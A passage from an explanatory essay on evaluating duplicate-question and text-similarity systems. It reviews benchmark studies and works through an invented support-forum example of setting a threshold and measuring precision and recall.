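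| nDCG for the top 3 to 10 pairs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| F1 for similar and dissimilar pairs, combined | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Results on the other two tasks | 0.70 and 0.82 | 0.70 and 0.91 | 0.82 and 0.91 |

Choosing a system by its Pearson correlation would have worked about as well as choosing at random. The best predictor of success on one real task was success on another, even when the tasks differed in language and type of text. With only 14 systems, the figures are imprecise, so an observed correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.8.

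Reimers and colleagues suggest choosing a metric based on whether the task compares a text with one other text or with many; whether it uses all the results, the best few or those above a threshold; and whether it needs a value, a rank or a category. For a system that shows the best few matches in order, they recommend nDCG. Their own results don't support that choice. Their third task was of this kind, and the combined F1 predicted performance on it better than nDCG did. They left testing the scheme to later work.

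*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 language models on four well-known commonsense reasoning benchmarks and eight tasks that should need the same skills, such as working out what a character wrongly believes. A model's rank changed by an average of six places between a benchmark and a task.

Gevers and Daelemans also tried a revised version of each benchmark, with reworded or filtered questions, and found no reliable improvement in prediction. One original benchmark had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for its reworded version. Removing shortcuts from a paraphrase benchmark may therefore make it a better test of meaning without helping it predict reliability in use. The eight tasks had only 31 to about 200 questions each, so chance alone would have moved some models several places in the rankings.

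None of these three studies covers a system that merges questions or reuses answers. A developer has to test such a system to know how well it works.

### A test for a support forum

Suppose a software company's support forum receives 5,000 new questions a month. A program searches the old threads for each new question. If it finds a close enough match, it closes the new question and links to the old thread. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

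The company first works out how much staff time each closure saves or loses. A correct closure saves five minutes. A wrong one loses 20, because the customer complains and someone has to reopen the question. Closing a question is therefore worthwhile only if the old thread is more than 80% likely to solve the problem. At exactly 80%, the expected saving (0.8 × 5 = 4 minutes) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes). If the program only suggested the old thread and left the question open, a wrong match would do almost no harm and the threshold could be much lower.

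Next, the company collects recent questions in the order they arrived, including misspelled and incoherent ones. It samples individual questions rather than pairs and uses the program's own search to find candidate matches, so that the negatives are the kind that occur in use. For each question, the search covers only threads that existed when the question was asked. Otherwise, the program could match the question with a thread started later.

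Each label should record whether it would be right to close the new question. Labellers see the new question, the old question and its answer, but not the program's score. They answer, "Would this thread solve the customer's problem without any further reply?" Two questions about exporting contacts may be paraphrases, but closing the new one is an error if the old answer describes a menu that no longer exists. One answer may also solve both "The app won't open since the update" and "Error 504 at launch", which are not paraphrases. Two people label each pair, and a third settles disagreements. If many pairs remain doubtful, the company should calculate precision twice, counting them once as right and once as wrong.

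### Setting the threshold and choosing a baseline

The company sets the threshold on one month's questions and tests it on the next month's. Here are the labels for 300 of the first month's best candidates, grouped by score:

| Score | Pairs | Correct | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 100 | 97 | 97 × 5 − 3 × 20 = 425 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 86 | 86 × 5 − 14 × 20 = 150 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 100 | 72 | 72 × 5 − 28 × 20 = −200 |

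The threshold should be 0.90, because the choice depends on the precision of the pairs just above the threshold. A threshold of 0.85 would give an overall precision of 255/300 = 85%, above the required 80%, but accepting the pairs in the last row would lose 200 minutes. Overall precision hides this loss because it includes the better matches in the rows above.

The company should run a word-overlap method through the same steps, with its own threshold. Such methods have beaten neural networks at finding duplicate bug reports, and they need little computing power. The company should test both methods on the same questions and look at the cases where their decisions differ. Suppose there are 60 such cases, and the neural model is right in 40 and word overlap in 20. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

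If the program uses a cross-encoder, the company should also run each pair in both orders and count how often the decision changes. A few dozen handwritten pairs can cover known dangers, such as a question about moving data from the old app to the new one paired with a question about the reverse. The results for these pairs should be listed separately, because the pairs weren't chosen to match how often such cases occur on the forum.

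### Measuring precision and recall

In the second month, the program records its decisions without closing anything. It flags 200 of the 5,000 questions, and the labellers find that 180 of the matches are correct, a precision of 90%. For a share p measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.042

The precision is therefore 90%, plus or minus about 4 points. The program would save time even at 86%. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

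This margin accounts only for chance variation in which questions arrived, not for labelling mistakes or later changes in traffic. It is also too small if the cases are not independent. For example, if a server failure led 30 customers to ask the same thing, those 30 matches are probably all correct or all wrong.

Recall is harder to measure because it depends on duplicates that the program missed, and nobody has a list of those. The company can draw 300 of the 4,800 unflagged questions at random and have people search the old threads for an answer to each. Suppose they find one for six of the questions, or 2%. That suggests 0.02 × 4,800 = 96 missed duplicates, so recall is

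180/(180 + 96) = 65%

Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, however. The true share could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, which would mean about 35 to 206 missed duplicates and a recall of 84% to 47%. The company knows precision to within 4 points but recall only to within almost 20, even though it examined more questions for recall.

The searchers will also overlook some old threads, which makes recall look better than it is. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that looks for faults in computer code, also overestimates recall, because the experts who listed the faults in its 50 code changes missed some. The incomplete lists also make precision look too low, as the missing labels do in QQP. The forum avoids that error because people check each flagged pair.

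Using several search methods would help people find more of the old threads. For each missed duplicate, they should record whether the program's search failed to find the thread or the model rejected it, because lowering the threshold can recover only the rejected ones.

### Repeating the test

The results go out of date when the product, the customers or the model changes. *CodeReviewBench* combines a continuous test on live data, which detects changes, with a fixed test that helps to identify what changed. The forum could do the same by keeping last month's labelled questions and checking 50 new matches every month. If precision falls only on the new matches, the traffic has probably changed. If it also falls on the old questions, the cause is more likely a change to the program.

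With fifty matches, the margin of error is about 8 points, so one bad month may be due to chance, but several in a row are unlikely to be. The company should also compare the labels with what customers do. If many customers reopen questions that the labellers considered solved, the labels lack criterion validity.

### Does rewording change the results?

Customers phrase the same question in many ways, but a benchmark usually has only one wording for it. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how much this matters for language models. They had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then gave the originals and the rewordings to 34 models.

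Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than they typically did on the new versions. On average, a model's answer varied across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions.

The order of the models changed little. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so more than 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. This is partly because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, no better than guessing, to 87%, and almost any test would put the extremes in the right order. The top three averaged 85%, 86% and 87%, and the overall τ is weak evidence that their order is reliable.

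Some of the drop in scores may also come from faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues checked them only indirectly, through the models' answers, and planned manual checks for later. They instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments, but in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, models must choose the ending that best continues an unfinished passage, so completing the passage could change the question. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and the drop may differ in size for current ones.

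The results support using a benchmark to choose between models whose scores are far apart, but not to decide how much to trust the top one. The forum needs a model that is right at least 80% of the time on its own customers' questions, and ranking first on a benchmark doesn't show that a model meets that requirement. Even the ranking has been shown to hold only across changes in wording. Several models changed rank when the task changed from judging labelled pairs to searching a cache.

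### The case for shared benchmarks

Building a separate test for every system takes a lot of staff time, while running a public benchmark takes almost none. In the forum example, two people each label the same 500 pairs, which takes about 25 hours in total at a minute and a half per pair. Searching old threads for 300 questions at ten minutes each takes another 50 hours. The program saves a little over eight hours a month, so it would take nine months to save as much time as the testing took.

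Public benchmarks also let researchers compare models on the same data and check each other's results. Nobody outside the company can check its forum test, because support questions contain names and account details that the company can't publish. A software vendor could also pick whichever private test made its product look best.

Privacy is a reason not to publish the questions, but the company can still test on them and publish its method, the number of pairs it labelled and the results. Keeping the questions private also prevents models from learning the answers in training, which is a risk with any public benchmark.

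The time required is a stronger argument, and for a small forum it may be decisive. But most of the 75 hours go into measuring recall, which matters less here because staff would simply answer a missed duplicate as they did before. Testing precision alone would take 25 hours. The company could also use public results to reduce a long list of models to two or three before labelling anything.

Running more public benchmarks is a poor substitute for that test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that a program could estimate models' scores on 35 of 49 benchmarks from their other scores, with a typical error below 15%. These estimates are too rough for choosing between closely matched models, but they suggest that one more benchmark often adds little information.

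Others want to make shared benchmarks more useful for particular purposes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing models' results on every question, not just the totals. Developers could then look only at results on questions like those their system handles. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool for searching more than 20 benchmarks for questions relevant to a given use. In one example, a search for questions about writing functions returned mostly Python questions, so someone working in another programming language would learn that the benchmarks don't cover it. The forum's developers might likewise find that no public dataset has pairs in which the wording matches but the old answer is out of date, and they would have to collect those pairs themselves.
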